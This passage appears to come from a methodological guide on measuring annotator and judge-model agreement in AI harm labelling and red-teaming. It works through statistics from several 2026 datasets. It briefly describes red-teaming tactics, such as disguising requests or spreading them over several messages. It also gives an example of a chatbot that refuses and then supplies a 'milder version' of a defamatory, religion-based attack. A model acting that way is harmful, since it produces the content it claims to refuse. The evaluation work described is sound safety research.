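Separate yes/no questions would solve that problem, because all three would tick both boxes, but they wouldn't help with differing standards. If A and B regard mockery of a religion as hate and C doesn't, the model will again count C's label as an error because A and B outnumber C. Later models such as GLAD, from 2009, add a difficulty for each item but still assume each item has one true label.

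### Separating item difficulty, annotator tendency and noise

*From Ground Truth to Measurement*, published in April 2026, borrows its approach from psychological testing, where researchers have long split errors into parts. For annotator i labelling item j on occasion t, the error is

β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

Here β is the item's difficulty for everyone, ρ is the annotator's lasting tendency to make errors, and σ is situational noise, such as tiredness. The paper then drops the assumption of one shared truth and gives each annotator an individual truth for the item, μ(j) + δ(i, j), where μ is the shared reading and δ is the annotator's stable departure from it.

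For harm labels, it matters whether an annotator has a different standard (δ) or applies the same standard badly (ρ). In one of the paper's illustrations, two people both consider sarcasm offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it, which is a difference in ρ. Someone who notices the sarcasm and thinks it harmless differs in δ. These two annotators would give the same labels, so telling them apart requires having each of them look again. The first would then withdraw the label, and the second would not.

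The researchers tried this on VariErr, the inference dataset in which four annotators later judged one another's explanations. They fitted three models, each predicting a different outcome. The figures below are standard deviations on a log-odds scale, so a larger figure means the outcome depends more on that factor.

| Outcome | Item | Person who labelled | Person who judged | Particular pairing |
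|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 | | |
| An annotator rejects their own explanation | 0.05 | 1.19 | | |
| A judge approves an explanation | 0.97 | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.48 |

Whether annotators departed from the consensus depended mostly on the item. They had about nine times higher odds of doing so on ambiguous items, but this is partly circular, because an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. Annotators were also somewhat less likely to reject their own explanations on ambiguous items, which suggests that many of the unpopular labels there were deliberate interpretations rather than careless mistakes.

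*From Ground Truth to Measurement* concludes that individual truths describe the data better than a shared one, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The paper's formal rule for individual truths requires the variances for labellers and pairings to be much larger than the variance for items. They were 0.02 and 0.23, against 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was for judges and reflects that some people approve explanations more readily than others, but a generous judge may still label items exactly as a strict one does. The pairings also include people judging their own explanations, which they tended to favour, so this preference may account for part of the 0.23.

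The second row has a similar problem. How often people withdraw their labels partly reflects how careful or self-critical they are, but it doesn't show whether their standards differ. The study also didn't measure situational noise, because nobody labelled an item twice. Instead, it treated two ways of scoring the same label as two occasions. One of them counted a label as correct when it differed from the consensus and its explanation had been rejected.

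The decomposition is still useful. Any project with several annotators per item can estimate how much labels vary by item and by person, and if it also collects repeat labels, it can estimate the noise. The paper notes that two annotators may consistently side with each other because they share a shortcut or training, and it treats the pattern as evidence of different readings, not proof.

### Learning each annotator's rule

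Variance figures show that annotators differ but not what they differ about. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), researchers at Apple and Harvard, tried to recover that from the labels alone, using what they call Annotator Policy Models. First, a language model extracts safety-related concepts, such as "ammunition", from a dataset, and software marks which of them appear in each text. One version had 483 concepts, with about ten present in a typical text. Then software fits a simple rule for each annotator that predicts "unsafe" from the concepts present. The rule might be a sum of weights, or a list such as "unsafe if it mentions a weapon and gives instructions". Concepts can only count towards "unsafe".

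The step that marks concepts is the same for everyone, so differences between two people's rules should reflect how they weigh what is in the text. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o label items twice, first treating weapons as safe and then treating drugs as safe. The rules recovered both policies, with the first relying on drug concepts and the second on weapon concepts.

The paper's headline accuracy on model annotators is over 80%, but the rules for several models fall short of it. On a set of drug and weapon conversations, the five models' rules were right 71% to 83% of the time. On a broader set, the range was 74% to 80%, and the list-style rules missed 38% to 52% of the items that the models had labeled unsafe. A rule that misses this many unsafe items can still point to a real difference between two annotators, but it describes each annotator's overall labeling poorly.

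The method's main test on people used DICES, the 350 chatbot conversations with 123 raters on which Fleisig and colleagues tested ways of removing annotators. The users in these conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot, and the raters had to judge only its reply. Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's rule with one learned from experts' labels and found three recurring differences:

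- Some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the reply was fine.
- Others marked a reply unsafe if it changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user.
- Others objected to friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

The researchers classify the first as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as gaps in the policy. That seems reasonable, but the labels alone can't establish it. An annotator who marks every conversation with a hateful user as unsafe may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a chatbot shouldn't answer such a user. The analysis also seems to include the 19 known spammers, so some of the individual rules may describe careless clicking. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show who disagrees about what, but not why. A project could use the rules to choose which annotators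 to interview and which items to show them.

They also concede that ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to tell apart. Suppose a policy writer clarifies that changing the subject counts as a safe reply. That fills a gap in the wording, but it also favors people who think a chatbot can politely move on from a falsehood over people who think it must challenge it. The gap may even have existed because the policy's writers couldn't agree.

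### How stable the differences are

If annotators' standards differ, a person's past labels should help predict their future ones. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a descriptive task, in which 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible) according to their own values. Language models then received ratings of 100 prompts and predicted each person's ratings of the other 50. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by about 25 points when it received the average ratings and by about 20 when it received the person's own. Most of the other models tested also did clearly better with individual ratings.

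People therefore differ in ways that carry over from one prompt to another. Part of the gain may come from how they use the scale, since someone who rates everything 20 points higher than average is easy to predict without knowing their values. The ratings also can't show whether the differences last for months. And the prompts were deliberately chosen to favour borderline cases, so disagreement in ordinary traffic is probably lower.

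Experts can differ just as persistently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute training session. Reliability was poor on every scale. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in single ratings that comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on ADHD.

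Alpha was lowest, at −0.20, for how well a reply explained the chatbot's limits. Alpha can fall below zero when one person rates much lower than another, because two ratings of the same reply always come from different people, while two ratings drawn at random sometimes come from the same person. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Although nobody rated a reply twice, random slips can't produce a pattern like that. In an interview, this psychiatrist explained giving high grades only to replies that expressly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A colleague thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

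Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that discussion could not settle unless someone gave up their clinical philosophy. But the wording of the scale could explain much of it. A 2 meant that the reply had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 meant that it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care where needed. A reply that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. One psychiatrist apparently marked such replies down for the missing statement, while another gave credit for the referral.

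Two yes/no questions would test whether the psychiatrists disagree because the replies are ambiguous or because their standards differ. Does the reply say that it comes from an AI, and does it recommend professional help? The psychiatrists would probably agree on both almost every time. They might still disagree about whether a reply without a disclaimer is acceptable, but that is for whoever writes the policy to decide.

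The paper also argues that the strict psychiatrist had a coherent outlook, because this person also gave the highest scores for potential harm. But a 5 on the published scale means no foreseeable harm, so by that scale the psychiatrist who was strictest about disclaimers was the least worried that the replies would hurt anyone. It is therefore safer to treat the strictness as a view about disclaimers than as part of a general philosophy.

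Annotators' comments can show which question they were answering. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, had 637 people rate AI-generated images, with about 32 ratings per image. For a picture of a secretary sitting on a table, 19 people gave sexual content as a reason the image was harmful and 18 gave stereotyping. One commenter described a stereotype of secretaries as sexualised women, which makes both labels right. Another image came from a request for red paint over a sleeping man. Twenty-eight people chose violence and four chose "not harmful", and several commented that without the explanation the paint looked like blood. Telling annotators whether to judge the image alone or together with the request might resolve most of that disagreement.

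The annotators also commented on things the form had no category for, such as distorted faces, and they tended to rate images as more harmful to others than to themselves. If the only question is "Is this harmful?", annotators have to choose whom to consider. Wang and colleagues received 5,372 comments, but a third of the annotators wrote none and 90 people wrote more than 20 each. Comments can reveal a reason the policy's writers missed, but counting them won't show how many annotators share it.

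### What group averages cannot show about individuals

Researchers often look for differing standards by comparing demographic groups. In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found a conversation in which a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Most millennial annotators called the reply unsafe, while most older annotators accepted it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Most college-educated annotators called this unsafe, but most of those with a high school education or less did not.

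These comparisons use the majority label in each group, which can make a small difference look like opposition. If 52% of one group and 48% of another call a reply unsafe, their majority labels are opposites even though the groups are nearly identical. Even if the figures were 60% and 40%, guessing a person's label from their group's majority would be wrong 40% of the time.

In *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues recorded annotators' age, education, politics and several other characteristics, along with psychological measures of values and empathy. These traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. The researchers point out that most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. Still, a person's own ratings of 100 prompts measure that person's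 standard much more directly than a demographic profile does.

A group average can justify recruiting a wider range of annotators, since it shows that a narrow pool might miss something, but that doesn't make it reasonable to assume that a particular annotator will represent their group, or to adjust someone's labels because of who they are. Oesterling and colleagues also warn against using their group findings to predict individual decisions.

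### Rewriting the policy as a test

The most direct way to test whether the policy causes a disagreement is to reword it. If clearer wording removes the disagreement, the old wording was at least part of the cause. If annotators all know what the new wording requires and still disagree, the disagreement comes from the items or from the annotators' standards.

A 2024 study of Meta's Llama models shows why this test is appealing and how easily other changes can affect it. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues sorted 21,504 model outputs into six categories, including answers, refusals and harmful refusals. Two people labelled each output, starting without written guidelines and adding them partway through. For one of the models, Llama 2-Chat 7B, disagreement fell from around 8% before the guidelines to around 3% afterwards.

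The guidelines probably helped, but other things changed too. The annotators were the paper's authors, and by then they had practised on many outputs and discussed the difficult ones. They might have agreed more even without written guidelines. The two figures also cover different outputs, and the later ones may have been easier.

It is also unclear whether the improvement had much to do with harm. In the three most common kinds of disagreement for that model, 159 of 204 cases were about whether a reply was a full answer, a partial answer or a failure to answer. The other 45 were about whether a refusal was harmful. One disagreement about harm came up only in discussion, over a model's statement that someone named Tanaka was too busy with his job as a ninja to visit Lebanon. An annotator with an East Asian background had marked this as harmful, and a North African colleague had overlooked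 it. Two people can't establish a difference between groups, but annotators can apply a general rule against stereotypes only when they recognize the stereotype.

A fairer test would randomly assign new annotators to the old or new wording and have both groups label the same items. With 400 items, if disagreement is 8% under the old wording and 3% under the new, the uncertainty interval for the reduction is roughly 2 to 8 percentage points. The interval would be wider if each group had only two or three annotators, since one unusual person could change the result.

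If the project tests only items on which annotators disagreed before, it needs the group with the old wording. Some of those disagreements were one-off slips that would disappear on any second labelling. If slips caused half of them, disagreement would fall by nearly half with no change to the policy, and anyone comparing only the results before and after would attribute the drop to the new wording. The test should also include items that annotators agreed on, because new wording sometimes settles one question but raises another.

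Higher agreement alone doesn't make the new wording better, since annotators can apply a bad rule consistently. In a descriptive project, wording that pushes everyone towards the same answer would remove the differences the project is meant to measure.

In a prescriptive project, it helps to ask annotators two questions about a sample of contested items: "What does the policy require here?" and "What do you think the label should be?" If their answers to the first question differ, the policy needs to be clearer. If they agree on the first and differ on the second, the policy is clear and some of them think it is wrong. More training won't resolve that disagreement, but their objections may be a reason to reconsider the policy.

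## Measuring agreement in red-teaming and harm-labelling pipelines

Red-teaming means attacking a model, usually with prompts written to make it produce something harmful, so that its developers find the weaknesses first. Several people, and often several models, handle each attack before it gets a final label. The red-teamer claims that the attack worked, a reviewer checks the claim, someone assigns harm categories, someone else settles disagreements, and a judge model may then label thousands more responses. Any of these steps can be unreliable while the others are fine, so each needs its own agreement figure.

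### One attack, step by step

Suppose a red-teamer asks a chatbot for a post calling Mr Haddad a liar like everyone else of his religion. The chatbot refuses, then offers a "milder version" that repeats the accusation. An annotator has to decide whether the attack succeeded. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, and many struggled with such cases. Some responses mixed refusal with harmful content. Others gave fictional bomb-making instructions that wouldn't work. Two interviewees couldn't decide whether quoting the lyrics of a pop song was a copyright violation.

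It helps to ask reviewers separately whether the response tried to do what the attacker wanted and whether the result could cause harm. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that operate phones at 700 risky moments, such as a screen asking for payment, and sorted each response into a safe action, an unsafe action or nothing useful. One agent, AutoGLM 9B, took the unsafe action only 9.5% of the time, but it did nothing useful 71.5% of the time. A single "harmful or not" label would have grouped those useless responses with the safe actions, making an agent that couldn't do the task look careful.

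The red-teamer's own claim is useful evidence of what the attack was meant to achieve, and projects have long collected such claims, as when attackers rated their own success in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study. But red-teamers know what they were hoping for and may want credit for finding it, so their claims shouldn't go into an agreement coefficient alongside the reviewers' labels. A project should count how many claimed successes the reviewers confirm, and have them check a sample of claimed failures too. Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 attacks and claim 300 successes, of which reviewers confirm 210. Reviewers also check 100 of the 700 claimed failures and find harm in 5, which suggests about 35 harmful responses among all 700. A dataset built only from claimed successes would then miss about one in seven harmful responses.

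| Step | What to save | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer's claim | The claim and the intended harm | Share of claimed successes, and of claimed failures, that reviewers call harmful |
| Independent review | Each reviewer's answer before any discussion | Alpha and positive agreement on harmful or not |
| Categories | Each reviewer's whole label set | Agreement for each category, and alpha with a distance between sets |
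| Severity | Each reviewer's level | Alpha with a distance table for the levels |
| Adjudication | The final label, who decided it and the reason code | Agreement between two adjudicators working separately on a sample |
| Judge model | The judge's label, version and instructions | Agreement with individual reviewers, set beside agreement between reviewers |

Projects most easily lose evidence of annotator disagreement during adjudication. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had two people decide whether an assistant should allow, warn, review or refuse each of 27,819 requests and draft answers, many of which came with images. The two agreed on 85.5% of the items, with a kappa of 0.755, and disagreed on about 4,000. For each disagreement, a lead adjudicator and a language model proposed labels, and three people who hadn't worked on the item voted without knowing the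 source of each proposal. If each item's final label had overwritten the first two, nobody could have calculated the 85.5% agreement, found out which pairs of actions people confused, or checked whether the adjudicators usually sided with the same annotator.

The record for each label should also include the version of the policy the reviewer used. Tang and colleagues rescored 200 stored outputs from Gemini 3.1 Pro after changing the rules on what an agent may do without asking the user, and the share counted as safe fell from 62.5% to 36.0%. Two reviewers using different versions of such rules would seem to disagree about the agent's behaviour, even if the difference came only from the rules.

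### Harm, category and severity are separate decisions

Reviewers need to know whether they are judging the prompt or the response before they can agree on harm. In He and colleagues' work, annotators who judge the response label a polite refusal of a harmful request "allow", because the refusal is safe to publish. If one reviewer labels the prompt and another labels the response, they will disagree on every attack that failed.

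Reviewers can agree that a response is harmful but disagree about how harmful it is. For *SalamahBench*, a benchmark of harmful Arabic prompts, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) had two experts label 1,440 responses from three Arabic language models. The experts agreed on 85.8% of responses when the label was safe or unsafe (kappa 0.714) and on 78.1% when it had three levels (kappa 0.598). They disagreed on 204 responses with the two-way label and 315 with the three-way label, so about a third of the three-way disagreements were about how bad a response was rather than whether it was unsafe. The two-way kappa is the relevant figure for a filter that blocks everything unsafe, while the three-way kappa matters if the middle level is treated differently.

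Labels for what a platform should do combine all these decisions. If one annotator chooses "warn" and another "refuse", they may disagree about the danger, the user's intentions or the rule. He and colleagues therefore also asked about the grounds for each action, such as whether the image showed a hazard and whether the user seemed malicious. Kappa on these questions ranged from 0.746 to 0.867. The lowest value is no better than the agreement on actions, but separate answers show which judgement is causing the disagreement.

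A reviewer who finds an item harmless has no severity to report. One solution is to make "harmless" the lowest severity level and calculate alpha over all items. Alpha then depends heavily on whether reviewers agree about which items are harmful, especially if most items are harmless. The alternative is to compare severity only on items that both reviewers found harmful, which excludes every item whose harmfulness they disputed. A report can easily include both figures.

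### Why category agreement looks better on items both called harmful

The same choice arises for categories. Many forms ask "Is this harmful?" first and show the list of categories only after a yes, so two reviewers can be compared on categories only if both said yes. In the following invented example, two reviewers label 100 items under forced choice:

| Labels | Items |
|---|---|
| Both hate | 18 |
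| Both harassment | 18 |
| Hate against harassment | 4 |
| Hate against harmless | 10 |
| Harassment against harmless | 10 |
| Both harmless | 40 |

The splits run equally in both directions. Here is the agreement with and without the items on which the reviewers disagreed about harm:

| | The 40 items both called harmful | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Scott's pi | 0.80 | 0.62 |
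| Positive agreement on hate | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The reviewers are good at telling hate from harassment once they agree that an item is harmful. But anyone deciding how far to trust a "hate" label needs the 0.72 from the full data, where a second reviewer would reject more than a quarter of those labels, mostly by calling the item harmless. Restricting the data to items that both reviewers consider harmful also leaves out most borderline items, as it did for violent hate on Twitter.

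In *SalamahBench*, two experts labelled the same random sample of 500 prompts, out of 10,754, and both called 390 of them harmful. Of these, 291 had a specific harm category, and the experts agreed on the category for 274 (94.2%). That figure excludes another 28 prompts because the experts disagreed about whether they were harmful. If all 28 had specific categories and counted as category disagreements, agreement would be 274 out of 319, or 85.9%.

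He and colleagues report a kappa of 0.817 for distinguishing "warn" from "review", compared with 0.755 for all four actions. The higher figure presumably covers only items on which both annotators chose one of those two actions. It is good evidence that people can tell a known danger from one that needs checking, the distinction the researchers cared about most, but it doesn't measure how often one annotator warned where the other saw no need to.

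### When annotators see a proposed category

The *SalamahBench* experts checked a category already assigned to each prompt instead of choosing one from a list. They first decided whether the prompt was harmful, then whether the category was correct. If they rejected the category, the prompt went into a group called "Others". Kappa was 0.82 for harmfulness, 0.84 for confirming the category and 0.89 for the final label.

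The experts disagreed about the final label on 45 prompts, including all 28 on which they disagreed about harmfulness. Kappa is still higher for the final label, but this doesn't show that categories were easier to assign, because chance agreement is only about 20% when labels are spread over a dozen categories, compared with about 69% for a yes/no question on which most answers are yes.

Confirming a proposed category is also easier than choosing one, and it hides overlap. *SalamahBench* uses the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. These include hate and defamation but not harassment. The comment about Haddad attacks his religion and, if he is honest, also makes a damaging false claim about him. If the form proposes hate, two careful annotators will both accept it. If it proposes defamation, they might both accept that too. They agree either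 way, and nobody finds out that the comment fits two categories. The researchers had also removed some of the overlap before the experts saw the prompts. One source dataset scored each prompt for several kinds of harm, and they kept only the highest-scoring kind.

Joint rejections count as agreement too, even if the two experts would have chosen different replacements. The published agreement and kappa imply that the experts rejected about 24% of the proposed categories, and that both rejected the proposed category on roughly 60 of the 291 prompts. This fits the finished benchmark, where "Others" holds 3,503 of the 8,270 prompts. If the experts had chosen different replacements every time they both rejected a category, their agreement on categories would have been about 73%, not 94%. The true figure is probably well above 73%, but the form didn't collect replacements. The high rejection rate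 is also evidence that the experts weren't merely clicking "correct".

Still, some deference is likely whenever a suggestion is visible, as in the studies of second reviews described earlier. Suppose that two annotators choosing freely would agree on 70% of items, and that each would choose the suggested category 75% of the time. Now suppose each accepts the suggestion without thinking on half of the items, independently of the other. They both do so on a quarter of the items and always agree there. On another half, only one does, and they agree 75% of the time. On the last quarter, both think for themselves and agree 70% of the time. Total agreement is

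0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.80

Agreement has risen by ten percentage points because the annotators did less work.

A project can measure how a suggested label affects agreement by hiding the suggestion on a random few hundred items and comparing agreement with and without it. Otherwise, it should describe the figure as agreement on confirming a label. Tang and colleagues separate label confirmation from independent agreement. In their check of whether cases were valid, reviewers who could see the first label marked 384 as correct and 59 as wrong, and skipped another 34. The paper calls this sequential quality control and doesn't compute an agreement coefficient from it. For the agreement study, two annotators labelled outputs without seeing each other's labels, the reference labels, the automatic scores or the name of the model.

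### How adversarial selection changes the sample

When a model refuses blatant requests, red-teamers disguise them, spread them over several messages or wrap them in a story. The project keeps the attacks that work, which are often the ones whose harmfulness is hardest to see. Suppose reviewers agree on 98% of clear items and 70% of borderline ones. In ordinary traffic where 5% of items are borderline, they agree 96.6% of the time. In a red-teaming set where 60% are borderline, the same reviewers agree 81.2% of the time. The drop comes from the mix of items, so retraining the reviewers would be a poor response to it.

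Selection can also raise agreement. One person Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed used an automatic filter to find adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose responses another safety model, Llama Guard, classified as harmful. If Llama Guard detects only the obvious cases, annotators will agree easily on the remaining items. Those items will also include its false alarms and omit any harm it misses.

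It therefore makes sense to report borderline items separately, as Tang and colleagues did. Their annotators agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative outputs (kappa 0.781) and on 85.0% of 40 borderline ones (kappa 0.748). These results are surprisingly similar, but with only 40 borderline outputs, the 95% interval for the second kappa runs from 0.57 to 0.91, so borderline outputs could be much harder than the others or no harder at all.

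The way people build these datasets also produces many rewordings of the same request. BeaverTails, a 2023 dataset, contains about 30,000 question-and-answer pairs, each of which can fall into several of 14 harm categories. Another interviewee found that most of the harmful actions in it were rephrasings of one another. Annotators who settle on a reading of one version will probably repeat it for the rest, so ten rewordings give much less information about agreement than ten different requests. A bootstrap should therefore draw each request with all its versions, just as it should draw whole conversations.

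A project should record whether each item came from a red-teamer's claimed success, a claimed failure, an automatic filter or ordinary traffic, and report agreement separately for each source. Readers need this to interpret figures such as the experts' kappa of 0.714 on the *SalamahBench* response set. Abdelnasser and colleagues chose roughly half of the set's 1,440 responses because at least one automatic safety model had flagged them. Unsafe responses therefore made up 42% of the set, whereas the most sensitive of those models flagged between 4% and 20% of everything the three chatbots wrote.

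### What recent datasets report

A dataset about people's attachment to chatbots shows how to report agreement on many overlapping categories. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 114 conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika donated. Three to five coders read each conversation and marked every message with any of 49 codes that applied. Fourteen codes describe ways of relying on the chatbot too much, such as trusting it to settle emotional questions, and 35 describe resulting harms, such as loneliness. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each code before the coders saw one another's labels, and the median was 0.76.

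That median covers 36 codes. Nguyen and colleagues report that alpha could not be estimated for the other 13, none of which appeared in the final labels. All 13 are harm codes, so for more than a third of the harms on its list, the study provides no evidence on whether people can recognise them. Of the 22 harm codes that did appear, eight are in only one message each, and one more example could have changed their alphas greatly. The median also gives each of these eight codes the same weight as "shares private life", which appears 608 times in the final labels.

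The paper's raw agreement is harder to interpret. Its median is 76.5%, but 34 of the 36 codes have an alpha of at least 0.60, and a yes/no code can hardly reach 0.60 unless raw agreement is about 80% or more, or much higher if the code is rare. The raw agreement and alpha figures therefore can't describe the same set of messages. Perhaps the percentages cover only messages that at least one coder marked. That would make them more informative, because they would exclude the thousands of messages that no coder marked. Projects can avoid this ambiguity by giving the number of items next to every figure.

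| Source | Items with two or more annotators | Decision | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnasser and colleagues, prompts | 500 of 10,754 | harmful or not | 94.4% | kappa 0.82 |
| Same prompts | 291 that both called harmful | proposed category correct or not | 94.2% | kappa 0.84 |
| Same prompts | 500 | final label | 91.0% | kappa 0.89 |
| Same project, responses | 1,440 | safe or unsafe | 85.8% | kappa 0.71 |
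| Nguyen and colleagues | all 114 conversations | each of 49 codes, present or absent | median 76.5% | median alpha 0.76, for 36 codes |
| He and colleagues | all 27,819 | one of four actions | 85.5% | kappa 0.76 |
| Tang and colleagues, representative | 158 | one of three outcomes | 86.1% | kappa 0.78 |
| Same project, borderline | 40 | one of three outcomes | 85.0% | kappa 0.75 |

All of these figures come from labels that annotators gave before adjudication or discussion, but they otherwise have little in common. He and colleagues collected two labels for every item, while the *SalamahBench* team relied on a single expert for about 95% of its prompts after finding high agreement on the random sample. That is a reasonable way to save money, and the kappa of 0.82 estimates the reliability of one expert's yes/no answer, which is what users get for most of the dataset. But 500 prompts spread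 over a dozen categories leave only a few dozen in many of them, too few to show that single labels are reliable for the rarer harms.

### Judge models that disagree with one another

Reviewers can't keep up with the largest projects. One competition mentioned in the interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues produced more than two million chats. Most projects of that size use judge models, and some use several in the hope that their errors will cancel out.

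Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested how well such judges agree. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered yes/no questions about responses that GPT-4o mini had written. In one group of 300, the chatbot had given advice in regulated fields such as finance or helped to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The other group of 56 concerned violence and similarly overt harms. The results for the English versions were as follows:

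| Question about the response | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |

For violence, the judges agreed moderately well about safety and very well about refusals, but their safety labels for regulated advice agreed no better than chance. These results support Abdelnasser and colleagues' decision to leave specialised advice out of *SalamahBench*, which they made because automatic safety models couldn't reliably detect whether a response carried the right disclaimer.

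Much of the disagreement about advice comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges mostly labelled them safe. If one of six judges labelled everything unsafe and the other five labelled everything safe, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges would agree, or 67%, and alpha would be about −0.20. The real figures look like a milder version of this pattern. Haiku was also fairly consistent with itself, with an alpha of 0.65 across reworded versions of the same response, so it was mostly applying a different standard rather than guessing. The instructions asked judges whether the response was safe. Adding a sentence on whether financial advice without a disclaimer counts as safe might remove much of the disagreement.

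Some of the study's most alarming figures concern a judge compared with itself. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated each response into five languages and checked whether the judge's answers changed. For the question about refusals in the advice group, one judge, Command A, gave matching answers 99.89% of the time, yet alpha was 0.00. These numbers are exactly what a single "yes" among 1,800 answers would produce. Suppose the judge called one translation of one response a refusal and said no to everything else. Five of the 15 pairs of answers for that response would differ, and averaged over 300 responses this gives

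Do = (5 / 15) / 300 = 0.00111

The chance that two answers drawn from all 1,800 differ is 2 / 1,800, or 0.00111, which equals the observed disagreement, so alpha is 0. If the judge had called all six versions of that response refusals, alpha would have been 1. Neither result would be a good reason to trust or drop the judge, because the sample contained almost no refusals. The low alpha on safety in English is a more serious problem, because the judges differed there on about a quarter of all comparisons.

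Consistency tests of this kind need no human labels and can catch real faults. For example, Gemini labelled a response safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because the Hindi version lacked a warning, although the English version lacked it too. However, a judge that labels every response "safe" would also pass all of these tests.

### Errors that judges share

High agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are accurate. Two judges who are each wrong on 10% of yes/no items agree 82% of the time if their errors are unrelated, 90% if they make half of their errors on the same items, and 100% if they make all of them on the same items. Their accuracy is the same in all three cases. Judges trained on similar data, or on one another's labels, could easily share mistakes, such as missing an insult that only speakers of one dialect would recognise.

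The *SalamahBench* response set shows this happening. Abdelnasser and colleagues compared three safeguard models, which are models built to detect harmful content, with the experts' final labels after adjudication:

| | Accuracy | Share of 610 unsafe responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% |
| Majority vote of the three | 67.8% | 28.5% |
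| Calling everything safe | 57.6% | 0% |

Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard flagged so few responses that they must have agreed with each other on at least 83% of all responses, nearly as often as the two experts agreed. Both safeguards missed at least 426 of the 610 unsafe responses. A majority vote did worse than Qwen3Guard alone, because the other two safeguards missed many of the same responses and outvoted it. The measured share of unsafe responses also depends on the choice of safeguard. Across all prompts and dialects, Qwen3Guard flagged 19.8% of responses from one chatbot, Karnak 1, as unsafe, while PolyGuard flagged 0.8%.

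### Comparing a judge with people

Whether Qwen3Guard's 84.7% is good depends on how often human experts agree with each other on the same responses. If two experts agree on only 85% of them, a judge can hardly be expected to match an expert much more often. If they agree on 97%, the judge is making many errors that an expert wouldn't.

Qwen3Guard's 84.7% agreement with the adjudicated labels is not directly comparable to the experts' 85.8%, which measures their agreement with each other before adjudication. When the experts split on a yes/no question, the adjudicator's answer matches one of them. If adjudication changed nothing else, their original labels matched the final ones about 93% of the time on average. Qwen3Guard is clearly behind by that standard, but this comparison favours the experts because their own labels helped to decide what counted as correct.

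The fair test measures the judge's agreement with each expert's original labels and compares it with the agreement between the experts, using the same items and the same coefficient. With three or more annotators, an even better test is to leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the judge or the omitted annotator more often matches the majority label of the others. Both tests are impossible if the project has kept only its final labels.

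A judge also needs testing on each category and on each model whose responses it will label. Qwen3Guard correctly labelled 92.5% of the responses to defamation prompts but only 70.8% of those about child sexual exploitation, where labelling every response safe would have scored 72.5%. It caught 29 of the 33 unsafe responses in that category, so most of its errors were false alarms. That may be acceptable in a filter, but it would badly distort an estimate of how often a model fails. When Abdelnasser and colleagues used ordinary Arabic chatbots as judges, Fanar 2 chose the correct label out of four for 65.6% of Karnak 1's responses but only 38.3% of its own. Validating that judge on one chatbot's responses would have given a misleading estimate of its accuracy on the other's.

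## Writing the reliability report

Most users of a harm dataset never meet its annotators, so they depend on the project's description of them. Developers often write very little. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports released with models and found their coverage of social impacts sparse and often superficial. Only developers can say with authority who did the moderation work, but those interviewed for the study gave such disclosures low priority unless they affected product adoption or legal compliance.

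Projects that report agreement are under pressure to make it look high. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of the managers among them aimed for high agreement because outsiders expected it, though they conceded that high agreement doesn't make labels correct. A useful report therefore has to give readers enough information to check the main agreement coefficient.

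### What to include

This section combines James's recommendations on what to report with those of Menzner and Leidner, roughly in the order that a project makes its decisions.

| Part of the report | What to state |
|---|---|
| Labelling policy | Version, date, full text, and any change during labelling |
| Categories | The complete list, including any that nobody used |
| Label format | One choice or several, whether every category needed an answer, and what counts as one item |
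| Annotators | How many in total and per item, with their training, background, pay and time limits |
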